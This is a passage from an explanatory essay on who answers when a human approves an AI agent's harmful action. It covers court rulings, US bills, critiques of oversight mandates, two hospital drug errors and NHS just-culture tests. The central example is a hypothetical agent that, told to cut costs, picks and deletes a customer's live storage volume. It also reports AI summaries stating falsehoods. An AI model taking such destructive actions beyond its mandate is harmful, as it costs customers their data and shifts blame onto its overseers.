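The court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The summaries included links, but the linked pages did not support the false statements, and evidence showed that very few users click through. The court compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher is liable even if readers skip the article, according to Chambers' *Defamatory AI summaries are you running risks*. The court also thought it reasonable to expect Google to check the answers, at least automatically, before showing them.

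PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's written reasons for denying Google the protection it has as a search engine. The court found that the AI summaries use their own words, that they contained claims that appeared in no source, and that victims would have no legal remedy if the law treated the summaries like ordinary search results. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

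The court gave weight to evidence of how people behave. A vendor that relies on its customers to review every output would be in a weaker position if a court asked how often they do. But the analogy with approvers is limited. Google's users had no duty to the publishers, while the engineer's employer paid her to check. The ruling also concerned published falsehoods, and it is an interim injunction, which a later judgment could change.

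### American officials on who answers for an agent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is similarly sceptical of companies that blame their software. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson thought companies described agents in human-sounding language to shield themselves from liability.

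Ferguson's comparison works well when a company orders an agent to do something harmful, but it fits the storage deletion less well. The company told the agent to cut costs, the agent chose the volume, and the engineer agreed. Any of the three could be the one who "told" the tool to delete it, if a tool can be said to choose at all. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent's principle most naturally makes the developer responsible, while Ferguson's makes the deployer responsible.

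Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs could help an approver by showing who gave the agent access to live data, but a log that recorded only her approval would mainly be evidence against her.

These remarks are not a rule, and the bakery could not sue under them, because only the FTC can enforce the consumer protection law it relies on. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation could show how the agency applies the principle.

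Criminal liability is less likely. The main American hacking statute applies only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer, and intent is hard to show when an agent breaks in without instructions. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An engineer who honestly believed that a storage volume was unused had no criminal intent.

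#### Proposals to make developers liable

Several bills would put more of the cost on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The November announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasized safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties.

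If Congress passed the draft bill, the bakery might become a "third party" with a claim against the developer. The developer would probably argue that the deletion was not an unintended action of the model because a trained engineer had approved it. The bill would protect approvers better if it stated what effect human approval has.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would give them a strong reason to improve their agents, but it could also make them pay for harm that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply with a backup. A third bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their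 models' hacking abilities, but none of these proposals is law.

### Do oversight mandates protect people or shift the blame?

The AI Act assumes that a competent person with authority can make a risky system safer. The policy scholar Ben Green disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that the evidence shows people generally can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override correct outputs.

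Green also argues that the mandates do harm even when people follow them properly. A government agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can point to its human reviewer as a safeguard and go ahead. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Without the reviewer, the agency might have had to justify using the algorithm.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person is for. She might be there to correct errors, to slow the system down, to give the affected person a human hearing, or to be held liable. These purposes conflict. A reviewer who has to keep up with the software can't also slow it down, and an organization that keeps a reviewer mainly to take the blame doesn't need to give her any real power to correct errors.

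Articles 14 and 26 answer part of this criticism. They mention automation bias and require the deployer to give overseers training, authority and support. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time for each decision. A deployer could appoint a qualified engineer, give her the power to reject any proposal, and then send her 200 proposals an hour. If both had to show that they had met their duties, the deployer would have the stronger case.

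There is still a good case for keeping the mandates. Without them, a deployer could remove its approvers and put nothing in their place. Even the testers of Claude Code, who blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, stopped some harm. If the law requires employers to give approvers authority and support, an approver also has grounds to refuse an impossible workload. And when a decision concerns a patient or a job applicant, a person can consider circumstances that the software has no field for.

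Green wants agencies to justify human oversight rather than simply remove it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans, then submit that justification to public review. For AI agents, deployers would have to test how many harmful proposals approvers catch at the intended pace. If approvers caught 14 percent, the deployer could not count their approval as its main safeguard. This rule is better than abolishing approval or accepting it on trust, because the organization that chose the arrangement has to prove that it works. However, Green's evidence comes mainly from government decisions about people, and checking whether a storage volume is empty can be much easier than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

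### When an employer may discipline the approver

Liability to customers and workplace discipline follow different rules. The software company may have to pay the bakery because its engineer was careless, but still be unable to dismiss her fairly. In other cases, it may be able to dismiss her even if she did nothing wrong.

The second situation is normal in most of the United States. Employment is usually "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, except an illegal one, such as race or protected whistleblowing. The employer doesn't have to show that it trained the engineer to use the agent, that it had a policy on approvals, or that anyone could have caught the error. Montana is an exception, and many union contracts and public employers also require a proper reason.

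Under a union contract, an arbitrator typically asks whether the employer had "just cause". A widely used list of tests from the 1960s would lead to these questions about the engineer:

- Did the company tell her what to check before approving a deletion, and what would happen if she didn't?
- Could she follow that rule at the pace she had to work?
- Did someone investigate fairly before deciding on the penalty?
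- Had the company treated other approvers the same way?
- Was the penalty proportionate to the error and to her record?

Many employers would have trouble showing that they treated employees equally. Uber, for example, dismissed only half of the test operators it caught using their phones, and an arbitrator would want to know how those it dismissed differed from the rest.

#### Britain and Germany

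British law protects most employees against unfair dismissal once they have two years' service, a threshold due to fall to six months in January 2027. In a misconduct case, the employer must genuinely believe that the employee did wrong and have reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. A log of the engineer's click would not be enough if nobody asked what her screen had shown. If the problem was poor performance, a fair employer normally warns her, offers training and gives her time to improve.

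One mistake can still justify dismissal if the job is dangerous enough. In *Taylor v Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a pilot after a single bad landing that damaged a passenger aircraft. The software company could argue that deleting customer records is comparable, but its argument would be weaker because, unlike a bad landing, the deletion could have been reversed if the company had kept a copy of the volume for $5. Its own decision not to keep one made the loss possible.

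In Germany, where most established employees outside the smallest firms have legal protection against dismissal, an employer usually has to give employees a formal warning before dismissing them for misconduct they could correct. The warning must identify what the employee did wrong, so "approved a harmful action" would be a weak basis. "Approved deletions without first opening the volume, which the written procedure requires" would be much stronger, but the company could write that only if it had such a procedure.

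None of these legal systems has a special test for AI errors. To defend a dismissal in Britain, Germany or a unionized American workplace, an employer should be able to produce a clear approval policy, records of the engineer's training on it, and evidence that her workload left time to follow it. The first two are easy and inexpensive to prepare in advance. The workload evidence is harder to produce, because it may show that the manager made the procedure impossible to follow.

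#### Can the employer make her pay?

After compensating the bakery, the software company might want to recover the $40,000 from the engineer. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. Employers there also cannot deduct the cost of an ordinary careless mistake from an employee's wages.

German labour courts divide the loss by how careless the employee was. She pays nothing for slight negligence and shares the loss with her employer for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence she generally pays all of it, though courts may reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to her salary. They also consider how risky the work was and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. An engineer who approved one bad deletion among thirty similar requests would have a good argument for paying little or nothing,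 while one who had disabled a warning to save time might owe a substantial part of her year's pay.

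## Two hospital drug errors and two responses to staff

Hospitals had to decide how to treat staff who made serious mistakes while using a computer long before companies used AI agents. In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a boy about 39 times his intended dose of an antibiotic. The hospital did not dismiss anyone. In 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, and a jury eventually convicted her of negligent homicide.

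Neither case involved AI, but in both, trained staff used software that made a dangerous mistake easy. The pharmacist and the nurse at UCSF resembled people approving an AI agent's action, because the boy could not get the antibiotic without their consent, though the order they approved came from a doctor. The Vanderbilt nurse picked a drug from a list on a screen, so she was more like someone giving a command than approving one.

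### How a boy came to swallow 38½ tablets

The patient, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, had come to UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. The main account of what went wrong comes from Robert Wachter, a doctor who ran UCSF's medical service and interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. He retells it in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

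The doctor meant to order one 160 mg tablet. She didn't notice that her screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, 38.6 kg:

160 mg per kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

Rounded to the nearest half tablet, that is 38.5 tablets, or 6,160 mg. With this slip, the number of tablets always equals the patient's weight in kilograms, so a 70 kg adult would have been due 70 tablets.

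The software displayed an alert, and the doctor dismissed it. The order then went to a pharmacist, who dismissed another alert and approved the dose. He was sharing a very small room with three other pharmacists and handling alerts about many other drugs. He also knew and respected the doctor, and thought the dose might be part of a new protocol.

The doctor and the pharmacist had both learned from experience that alerts rarely mattered. Wachter says in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that each month physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts and intensive care monitors produce 2.5 million, or nearly one a second. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, adds that the software did not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. The doctor and the pharmacist therefore had little reason to treat an alert about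 a 39-fold overdose differently from the others.

Next, a $7 million robot packed the tablets. It had replaced a person and could only count. Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician filling the order by hand would have stopped about halfway through pouring out the tablets and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

#### The nurse's bar-code check

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor that night. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office, it can have serious consequences* (2016), she thought the dose was strange and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research program. But she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she believed her bar-code scanner would tell her whether it was right.

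When she scanned the first tablet, the screen showed that she needed 38 more. She unwrapped them all, and the boy swallowed them. He later complained of tingling and felt "numb all over". Then he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The scan confirmed that the nurse was giving what the doctor had ordered, but it could not detect that the order was wrong. An approver could make the same mistake with an AI agent if her screen showed a green tick whenever a command matched the agent's plan. The tick would correctly show a match even if the plan was to delete the wrong storage volume.

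The nurse's doubts were the best chance of preventing the overdose, but no computer recorded them. Only she could explain that she had taken the scan as an answer to those doubts.

### What UCSF did afterwards

UCSF fired none of the staff involved. When the Lean Blog interviewer said that nobody seemed to have been blamed or punished, Wachter agreed. The doctor, pharmacist and nurse spoke to him openly on condition that he not name them. The boy and his mother also agreed to the story being told.

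The hospital discussed the case publicly because its leaders had learned that other hospitals were seeing similar errors as they adopted new computer systems. Its website published an interview, UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), in which Wachter said that "we gave a kid 39 antibiotic pills at one time". He also described the overdose in a keynote address to fellow hospital doctors that year. Seegert reports that the hospital changed both its records software and its internal processes.

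Wachter also concluded that any member of staff should be able to stop a process that seems wrong without suffering for it, as workers on some assembly lines can. The nurse had not felt she had permission to do this.

This account warrants some caution because Wachter was a senior figure at the hospital he described and was promoting a book. He had little reason to look for staff who felt that UCSF had treated them badly. But he also reported details that embarrassed the hospital, such as the pharmacists' working conditions, and he is not opposed to holding individuals accountable. He told Lean Blog that he didn't believe hospitals that blamed a 50 percent hand-washing rate on a system problem, because there were gel dispensers every three feet. He thought their staff were choosing to ignore a reasonable rule.

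### How a Vanderbilt nurse took the wrong drug

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt on December 24, 2017, with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving, and doctors wanted a scan to look for the cause of the bleeding. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit, agreed to take it to her.

Federal inspectors reconstructed the next hour for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare program. Their findings appear, alongside the hospital's response, in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018):

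| Time on December 26 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | A doctor's order for Versed entered the computer |
| 2:49 p.m. | The pharmacy verified the order, which made Versed available from the drug cabinet |
| 2:59 p.m. | Vaught took vecuronium, a paralysing drug, from the cabinet |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff called for emergency help because Murphey was not responding |

Murphey died shortly after one o'clock the next morning.

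The cabinet was a computerized dispenser that normally released only the drugs a pharmacist had approved for a patient. Vaught looked for Versed under Murphey's name and didn't find it, although it had been available for ten minutes. The cabinet listed drugs by generic name by default, and Versed's generic name is midazolam. To search by brand name, she would have had to press a separate button.

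She then used the override function, which gives nurses access to many more drugs in an emergency. She typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium. She was also training a new nurse at the time, and was explaining why they were about to test another patient's swallowing.

#### The warnings and checks she missed

Vaught missed several chances to notice the mistake:

- The cabinet displayed a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. Court documents reported by WAER (2022) count at least five warnings or pop-ups in all.
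- Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed before use. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without checking the name on the front.
- The vial's red cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent.
- She left after giving the injection and did not watch for a bad reaction.

Murphey then lay in a room for up to half an hour. Radiology staff could see her on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. They thought she had closed her eyes because of the light.

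Other people's decisions had left Murphey less protected. The radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because they thought she would need monitoring, but her own nurse said monitoring was unnecessary. Vanderbilt had not yet installed bar-code scanners in radiology. A scan would probably have caught the error because the drug did not match the order, whereas at UCSF the order itself was wrong.

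Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in Vaught's unit, testified that nurses often used overrides at that time, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The hospital had recently changed its electronic records system, and another former Vanderbilt nurse testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets. Vaught told the state nursing board that you "couldn't get a bag of fluids" without an override.

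### What Vanderbilt failed to report

A colleague noticed the vecuronium label within about 15 minutes of Vaught giving him the used vial. Vaught told the inspectors that she immediately informed the doctors treating Murphey about her mistake and filed an incident report that afternoon. Vanderbilt fired her on January 3, 2018, for not doing basic checks of the patient, drug, dose, route and time, according to a timeline from UT Law CLE. That month it settled with Murphey's family in an agreement that barred them from discussing the error publicly.

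The inspectors found a series of failures in what the hospital recorded and reported:

- It did not report the death to the Tennessee Department of Health, as the law required.
- Murphey's medical record did not show that Vaught had given her vecuronium, or how much.
- The county medical examiner's office was told only that there might have been a medication error, without the name of the drug. It left the case to the hospital's doctors, and the death certificate gave the brain bleed as the cause.
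- Murphey's record did not document what doctors had told her family, although hospital policy required it. Vanderbilt's risk manager said that staff had told the family of a possible error at once.

Inspectors went to the hospital in October 2018 after an anonymous tip and concluded that its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS threatened to end Vanderbilt's Medicare agreement on December 9 unless the hospital corrected the problems (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*). The agency accepted a correction plan on November 29 (Nashville Medical News, *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, 2018). The hospital's chief executive later admitted that its response had been "too limited" (Fortune, 2022).

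An internal Vanderbilt team analysed the error, and by March 2018 the hospital had removed vecuronium from the override list and begun training staff on sedation. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because doctors may need it within seconds. When the inspectors asked a pharmacist to demonstrate, the pharmacist typed "RO" and rocuronium appeared on the screen. The inspectors thought Vanderbilt needed further safeguards, while the hospital argued that delaying access could also kill patients.

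### The conviction and sentence

The Department of Health closed its case against Vaught without taking action. State officials then met in January 2019, shortly before prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Months later, the department reopened her licensing case, and she eventually lost her licence.

KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* describes state investigator Ramona Smith's testimony about that meeting. The department believed Vanderbilt "carried a heavy burden of responsibility", but did not discipline the hospital because a department lawyer said discipline required gross negligence. Smith's own investigation covered only Vaught. She thought it odd that the death certificate described the death as natural, but did not investigate whether that was a crime.

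On March 25, 2022, the jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. It did not convict her of reckless homicide, which requires knowing of a risk and disregarding it. She faced up to eight years in prison, but in May the judge gave her three years of probation, after which the court would clear her record if she met the conditions, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

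Vaught's lawyer called her a "disposable person" whom others had blamed to protect a prestigious hospital. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She had no control over the cabinet's search settings or the missing scanner, but she could have read the label.

### The case for prosecuting Vaught

Prosecutors argued that this was not a mistake any nurse could easily make. Their filings, summarized in AP's *Records*, listed at least ten errors. Donna Jones, a nurse and legal consultant, testified for the state that Vaught had fallen below the standard of care by taking the wrong drug, not reading its name, missing the warning on the cap and leaving the patient.

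The widespread use of overrides explains how Vaught could get vecuronium from the cabinet, but not why she injected a drug without reading its name. The order wasn't an emergency, and reading the label would have taken a second or two, so skipping it was plainly careless by Learned Hand's formula. Having to mix the powder should also have made her stop.

Michigan Public (2022) reports that the prosecutor, Chad Jackson, compared Vaught to a drunk driver who kills a bystander, but said she was worse because it was as if she had been "driving with [her] eyes closed". Like Vaught, a drunk driver doesn't intend to kill anyone, and few people think that makes prosecution unfair. The comparison is weaker when it comes to awareness of the danger, because drunk drivers usually know they have been drinking, whereas Vaught believed she was holding Versed.

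Prosecutors described the case as an indictment of one careless nurse, not of her profession. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* takes a similar position, arguing that a just culture protects staff only if they make a minimal effort to use the safety mechanisms, and that others can still learn from an error when the person who made it faces serious consequences. On this view, what happened to Vaught gives a nurse who reads her labels no reason to hide an honest mistake.

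Murphey's son said at the sentencing hearing that she would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence. The trial also gave the family a public account of her death, after the settlement had required them to keep quiet.

### The case against prosecuting her

Nursing and medical organizations warned that the prosecution would make nurses less open about mistakes and worsen the nursing shortage. The first concern is more serious because Vaught admitted the mistake the same afternoon, and her later account to the inspectors included several of the failures that prosecutors used against her. Another nurse in her position could reasonably decide to call a lawyer before filling in an incident report.

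Prosecution is also a poor way to prevent errors people don't know they are making. Vaught never decided to risk giving a paralysing drug. The threat of prison could persuade nurses to read labels more carefully, but the danger of killing a patient should already do that. Changing the cabinet to search both brand and generic names would have helped every nurse who used it, including those who were tired or distracted.

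A criminal case also directs attention to one defendant. Smith's investigation, for example, left out the hospital. The patient-safety organization ECRI discussed Murphey's death in a post about avoiding the "blame game" when preventing medical errors.

Someone can oppose prosecution and still support other punishment. In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *When is a Medical Error a Crime?*, Wachter discusses an earlier case in which a nurse, Julie Thao, ignored a warning label and bypassed a bar-code check during a double shift. He thinks her hospital should have suspended her and could arguably have fired her. But he sees no role for the criminal courts unless employers and licensing boards cannot deal with the problem.

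Prosecutors in Tennessee could cite that condition in reply. The system that was supposed to make prosecution unnecessary had worked badly, since the licensing authority had closed Vaught's case without action and her employer had not reported the death to the state. But the authorities could have reopened the licensing case without charging her, and once she had lost her licence she could not repeat the error as a nurse. Vanderbilt's failure to report the death is a better argument for penalizing the hospital than for prosecuting the nurse who had reported it internally.

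#### Nurses who stopped using overrides

Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that after the trial she would override a cabinet only for basic saline, even if this delayed a patient's care. Her decision is evidence that prosecution can change behaviour. Whether this change makes patients safer depends on how many wrong drugs she avoids and how many patients wait too long for the right one. Approvers who fear prosecution could similarly reject any proposal they don't fully understand, including some urgent repairs.

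### Laws to protect health workers from prosecution

Hundreds of supporters gathered outside the courthouse when the judge sentenced Vaught. Tina Vinsant, the nurse who organized the protest, said her group had spoken to Tennessee lawmakers about protecting nurses from prosecution for medical errors and would seek similar laws "in every state".

Kentucky passed such a law in 2024. House Bill 159 makes health care providers immune from criminal liability for harm that arises from their services, unless they commit gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct.

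It is unclear whether this law would have protected Vaught. A defence lawyer could point out that the jury did not find her guilty of reckless homicide. A prosecutor could answer that she was grossly negligent because she injected a drug from a vial marked as a paralysing agent without reading its name. If so, the law would allow the case to continue. The law more clearly protects someone like the UCSF nurse, who used the required check but misunderstood what she could learn from it.

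The immunity also covers only criminal charges. A Kentucky hospital can still dismiss a nurse for an honest error, and a licensing board can revoke her license. For most staff, these penalties are much more likely than prison, so a nurse may still have reason to keep quiet about an error.

### What each response brought to light

The two hospitals' responses differed in more than how they treated staff:

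| | UCSF | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2013 | December 2017 |
| Harm | Seizure and an extra week in intensive care | Death |
| Treatment of staff | Nobody dismissed | Nurse dismissed, and later convicted |
| How the public learned of it | The hospital chose to discuss it | An anonymous tip led to an inspection |
| When the public learned of it | By March 2015 | November 2018 |

UCSF's account came out more than a year after the overdose, while the public learned of the Vanderbilt error about 11 months after it happened. But Vanderbilt had not intended to publish anything, and its error might have remained secret without the tip.

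UCSF's staff explained what they were thinking at each step, so Wachter could connect their explanations to the alerts, the crowded pharmacy and the purpose of the bar-code scan. Another hospital could use his account to check its own system for the same weaknesses. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, most of the public evidence came from inspectors and from witnesses at a trial, where each side had a reason to emphasize some facts and leave out others. The hospital never confirmed or denied that its nurses widely used overrides to get around delays, although this was central to judging Vaught's conduct.

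Still, the legal process uncovered facts that the settlement would have kept hidden. Smith's evidence about the hospital's heavy responsibility became public because prosecutors called her as a witness. Investigators with legal powers can obtain records and testimony that an organization would rather withhold. Inspectors have some of those powers too, and they had exposed many of the hospital's failures before Vaught was charged.

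The Vanderbilt case is also a poor illustration of the argument that punishment makes staff hide errors. Vaught reported her error before anyone had punished her, but the hospital failed to pass the information on. If her conviction made people less candid, it would have affected nurses who heard about it later, and the record of her own case can't show that effect.

#### Why two cases cannot settle the argument

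The UCSF boy survived and Murphey died, which makes it hard to attribute UCSF's openness to its leniency or Vanderbilt's secrecy to its punishment of staff. Vanderbilt had more to fear from publicity, and prosecutors in Tennessee had a death to investigate. UCSF might have been less forgiving, or less willing to talk, if the boy had died.

The staff also behaved differently. The UCSF nurse had doubts and used the check her hospital required, while Vaught used an override and did not read the label. Three people at UCSF had approved the dose, which made it harder to single one out. At Vanderbilt, Vaught alone chose, mixed and injected the drug. Even under the same policy, the two hospitals could reasonably have treated their staff differently.

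The hospitals were in different states, with different prosecutors and regulators, and a senior doctor at UCSF was writing a book about this kind of error. His interest may be as good an explanation for the hospital's openness as its leniency toward staff. Any of these differences could have changed what the public learned, even if neither hospital had punished anyone.

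## How just-culture programs decide who is at fault

UCSF dismissed nobody after its overdose, while Vanderbilt dismissed its nurse within eight days. A nurse at another hospital could not predict from either case what would happen to her. A just-culture policy should make the response predictable, because managers ask the same questions about each suspected fault, and the answers determine whether the person needs support, coaching or discipline.

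### From aviation to hospitals

The best-known version of just culture comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *The canary in the coal mine*, by the air traffic controller Baumgartner (2023), dates his work on safety culture to 1997. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept further back, to aviation in the 1980s. Reason argued that staff report errors only if they trust their organization not to punish honest ones. But an organization that promised never to punish anyone would also lose their trust, because they would see reckless colleagues go unpunished. Staff therefore need to know in advance which acts can be punished.

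David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who had worked on aircraft maintenance errors, brought the idea to hospital executives in a 2001 primer. Many American hospitals later adopted his three categories of behaviour. In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) first used a decision tree based on Reason's work and replaced it in 2018 with five tests, according to NHS England's *A just culture guide*.

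### Three categories of behaviour

Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, define the categories, and *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a 2025 article, gives the usual response to each. An engineer who approves an AI agent's harmful deletion could fall into any of them:

| Category | Meaning | Response | Example |
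|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An honest mistake or slip | Support the person and redesign the system | She misreads the name of the storage volume |
| At-risk behaviour | Skipping a safeguard, often because the risk has come to seem small or normal | Coach the person | She no longer opens volumes because the agent has always been right |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Consider discipline | She suspects that the volume holds live records but approves anyway to finish early |

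Just-culture programs base their response on the behaviour, not on how much harm followed. An engineer who recklessly approves deleting a volume that turns out to be empty should face discipline, while one whose honest slip destroys customer records should not. Managers find this hard. McCarthy (2025), in *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, warns that in hindsight the severity of the outcome skews people's judgment.

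The log would look the same in all three examples, so managers need the engineer's own account to tell them apart. Engineers are least likely to give a candid account in an organization with a history of punishing people.

### The five tests in the NHS guide

The 2018 guide doesn't ask managers to choose a category. They answer a series of questions and stop as soon as an answer leads to a recommendation. EPUT's *A just culture guide*, a copy released by an NHS trust in Essex, gives the full text:

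1. Deliberate harm: did the person intend to cause harm? If so, managers may suspend her and contact the police or her professional regulator.
2. Health: are there signs of substance abuse, or of physical or mental illness? If so, managers follow the organization's policy on substance abuse or refer her to occupational health.
3. Foresight: did an agreed procedure or accepted practice cover the action? Was it workable and in routine use? Did she knowingly depart from it? If any answer is no, singling her out is unlikely to be appropriate.
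4. Substitution: would peers with comparable experience and qualifications have done the same in similar circumstances? Did she miss training that her peers received? Did senior colleagues fail to supervise her as they normally should? If any answer is yes, singling her out is again unlikely to be appropriate.
5. Mitigating circumstances: were there any significant ones? If so, managers take advice on how much they should count. If not, the options range from training and closer supervision to disciplinary proceedings.

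If the person was healthy and meant no harm, managers can reach the last of these outcomes only if seven answers count against her: three in the foresight test, three in the substitution test and one on mitigation. Managers should use the guide only when an investigation has already raised a concern about an individual, and the wider investigation continues whatever the result.

Managers must also assess one action at a time. NHS England's *Scenarios to support training in using a just culture guide* (2018) includes an invented case that closely resembles routine approval. A midwife steals pethidine, an opioid painkiller, and injects women in labour with water instead. Three colleagues have countersigned the doses without watching her give them. One policy requires them to watch, but another forbids them to leave a woman in active labour, and countersigning without watching has become normal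 in the unit.

The thief fails the first test. The three colleagues probably pass the third test, because they could not follow both policies, and the fourth, because everyone in the unit did the same. Clearing them under the guide would not imply that the procedure was any good, since their signatures were worthless as a safeguard.

### Assessing the engineer

To apply the tests to the engineer from the opening example, the company would need more than the log of her click. Suppose her screen showed the volume's name, its size and the agent's note that it was unused, but not its contents or when anyone had last opened it. Company policy required approvers to "review each request" but didn't specify how. She had approved thirty similar requests since lunch while doing her own work. Eight colleagues with the same job usually approved such requests within ten seconds, and none of them opened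 the volumes first.

In a second version, the company requires a ten-second automatic check that lists any files people have used in the past 30 days. The engineer learned about the check in training, but she switched it off that morning to get through the queue faster, while her eight colleagues left it on.

| Question | Original case | Check switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Did she intend harm? | No | No |
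| Was she ill or misusing drugs or alcohol? | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Did a procedure cover the action? | Only a vague instruction | Yes |
| Was it workable and in routine use? | No | Yes |
| Did she knowingly depart from it? | No | Yes |
| Would her peers have done the same? | Yes, though the assessment has already ended | No |
| Did she lack the usual training or supervision? | Not needed | No |
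| Were there mitigating circumstances? | Not needed | None known |
| Result | Don't single her out | Action by her managers, possibly discipline |

In the original case, the number of requests matters because it affects whether the engineer could realistically have done a careful review. The screen is also relevant, since it could reasonably have led her to think that reading the agent's note was the review. The substitution test would clear her even if her manager objected that any engineer knows "review" means looking inside the volume, because none of her peers looked either.

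A software company is better placed than most hospitals to judge whether a person's peers would have done the same, because it has logs of what those peers approved. It could also test this by sending colleagues a harmless copy of the request. Most would approve it if they resembled Anthropic's testers.

The substitution test also has a weakness, because an approver who never checks the agent's proposals will pass it if nobody else checks them. The result is fair to her, since dismissing one of nine people with the same habit would be arbitrary, but customers remain in danger unless the company changes how all nine work.

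#### Where the second answer changes

Switching off the check changes the result at the foresight test, where all three answers are now yes. The substitution test doesn't rescue her because her colleagues left the check on. But one new fact could reverse the result:

- If half the team had also switched the check off, the substitution test would clear her.
- If it took ten minutes and not ten seconds, it would not have been workable with thirty requests in an afternoon.
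- If her manager had told her to clear the queue by five o'clock, that could be a mitigating circumstance.

The company should find out about all three before it disciplines her.

Managers assess each action on its own, so they would also have to judge switching off the check separately from approving the deletion. She is mainly at fault for switching off the check, which she did before the harmful request arrived.

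The last NHS outcome covers anything from training to discipline, so her managers still have to decide how serious her conduct was, and Marx's categories can help. If she thought the check only repeated the agent's work, her conduct was at-risk behaviour and calls for coaching. It looks reckless if she had seen the check catch a live volume the week before.

One NHS training scenario has the same structure. A doctor confirms from an X-ray that a feeding tube is in a patient's stomach when it is in her lung. He knew he had to complete the hospital's training before doing such checks, but considered it "bureaucracy gone mad". The notes for trainers suggest that some staff need individual attention even if they never intended harm. The nurse who relied on his word is harder to judge, because she usually checked the list of qualified doctors, but colleagues were using both ward computers.

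### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher whose two stories of failure Engelland used, objects that the line between an honest mistake and an unacceptable act is a judgment someone has to make, and he asks who has the authority to make it. In the engineer's case, it might be the manager who set her workload. If he decides that thirty reviews in an afternoon were manageable, he clears himself and makes her more likely to be disciplined.

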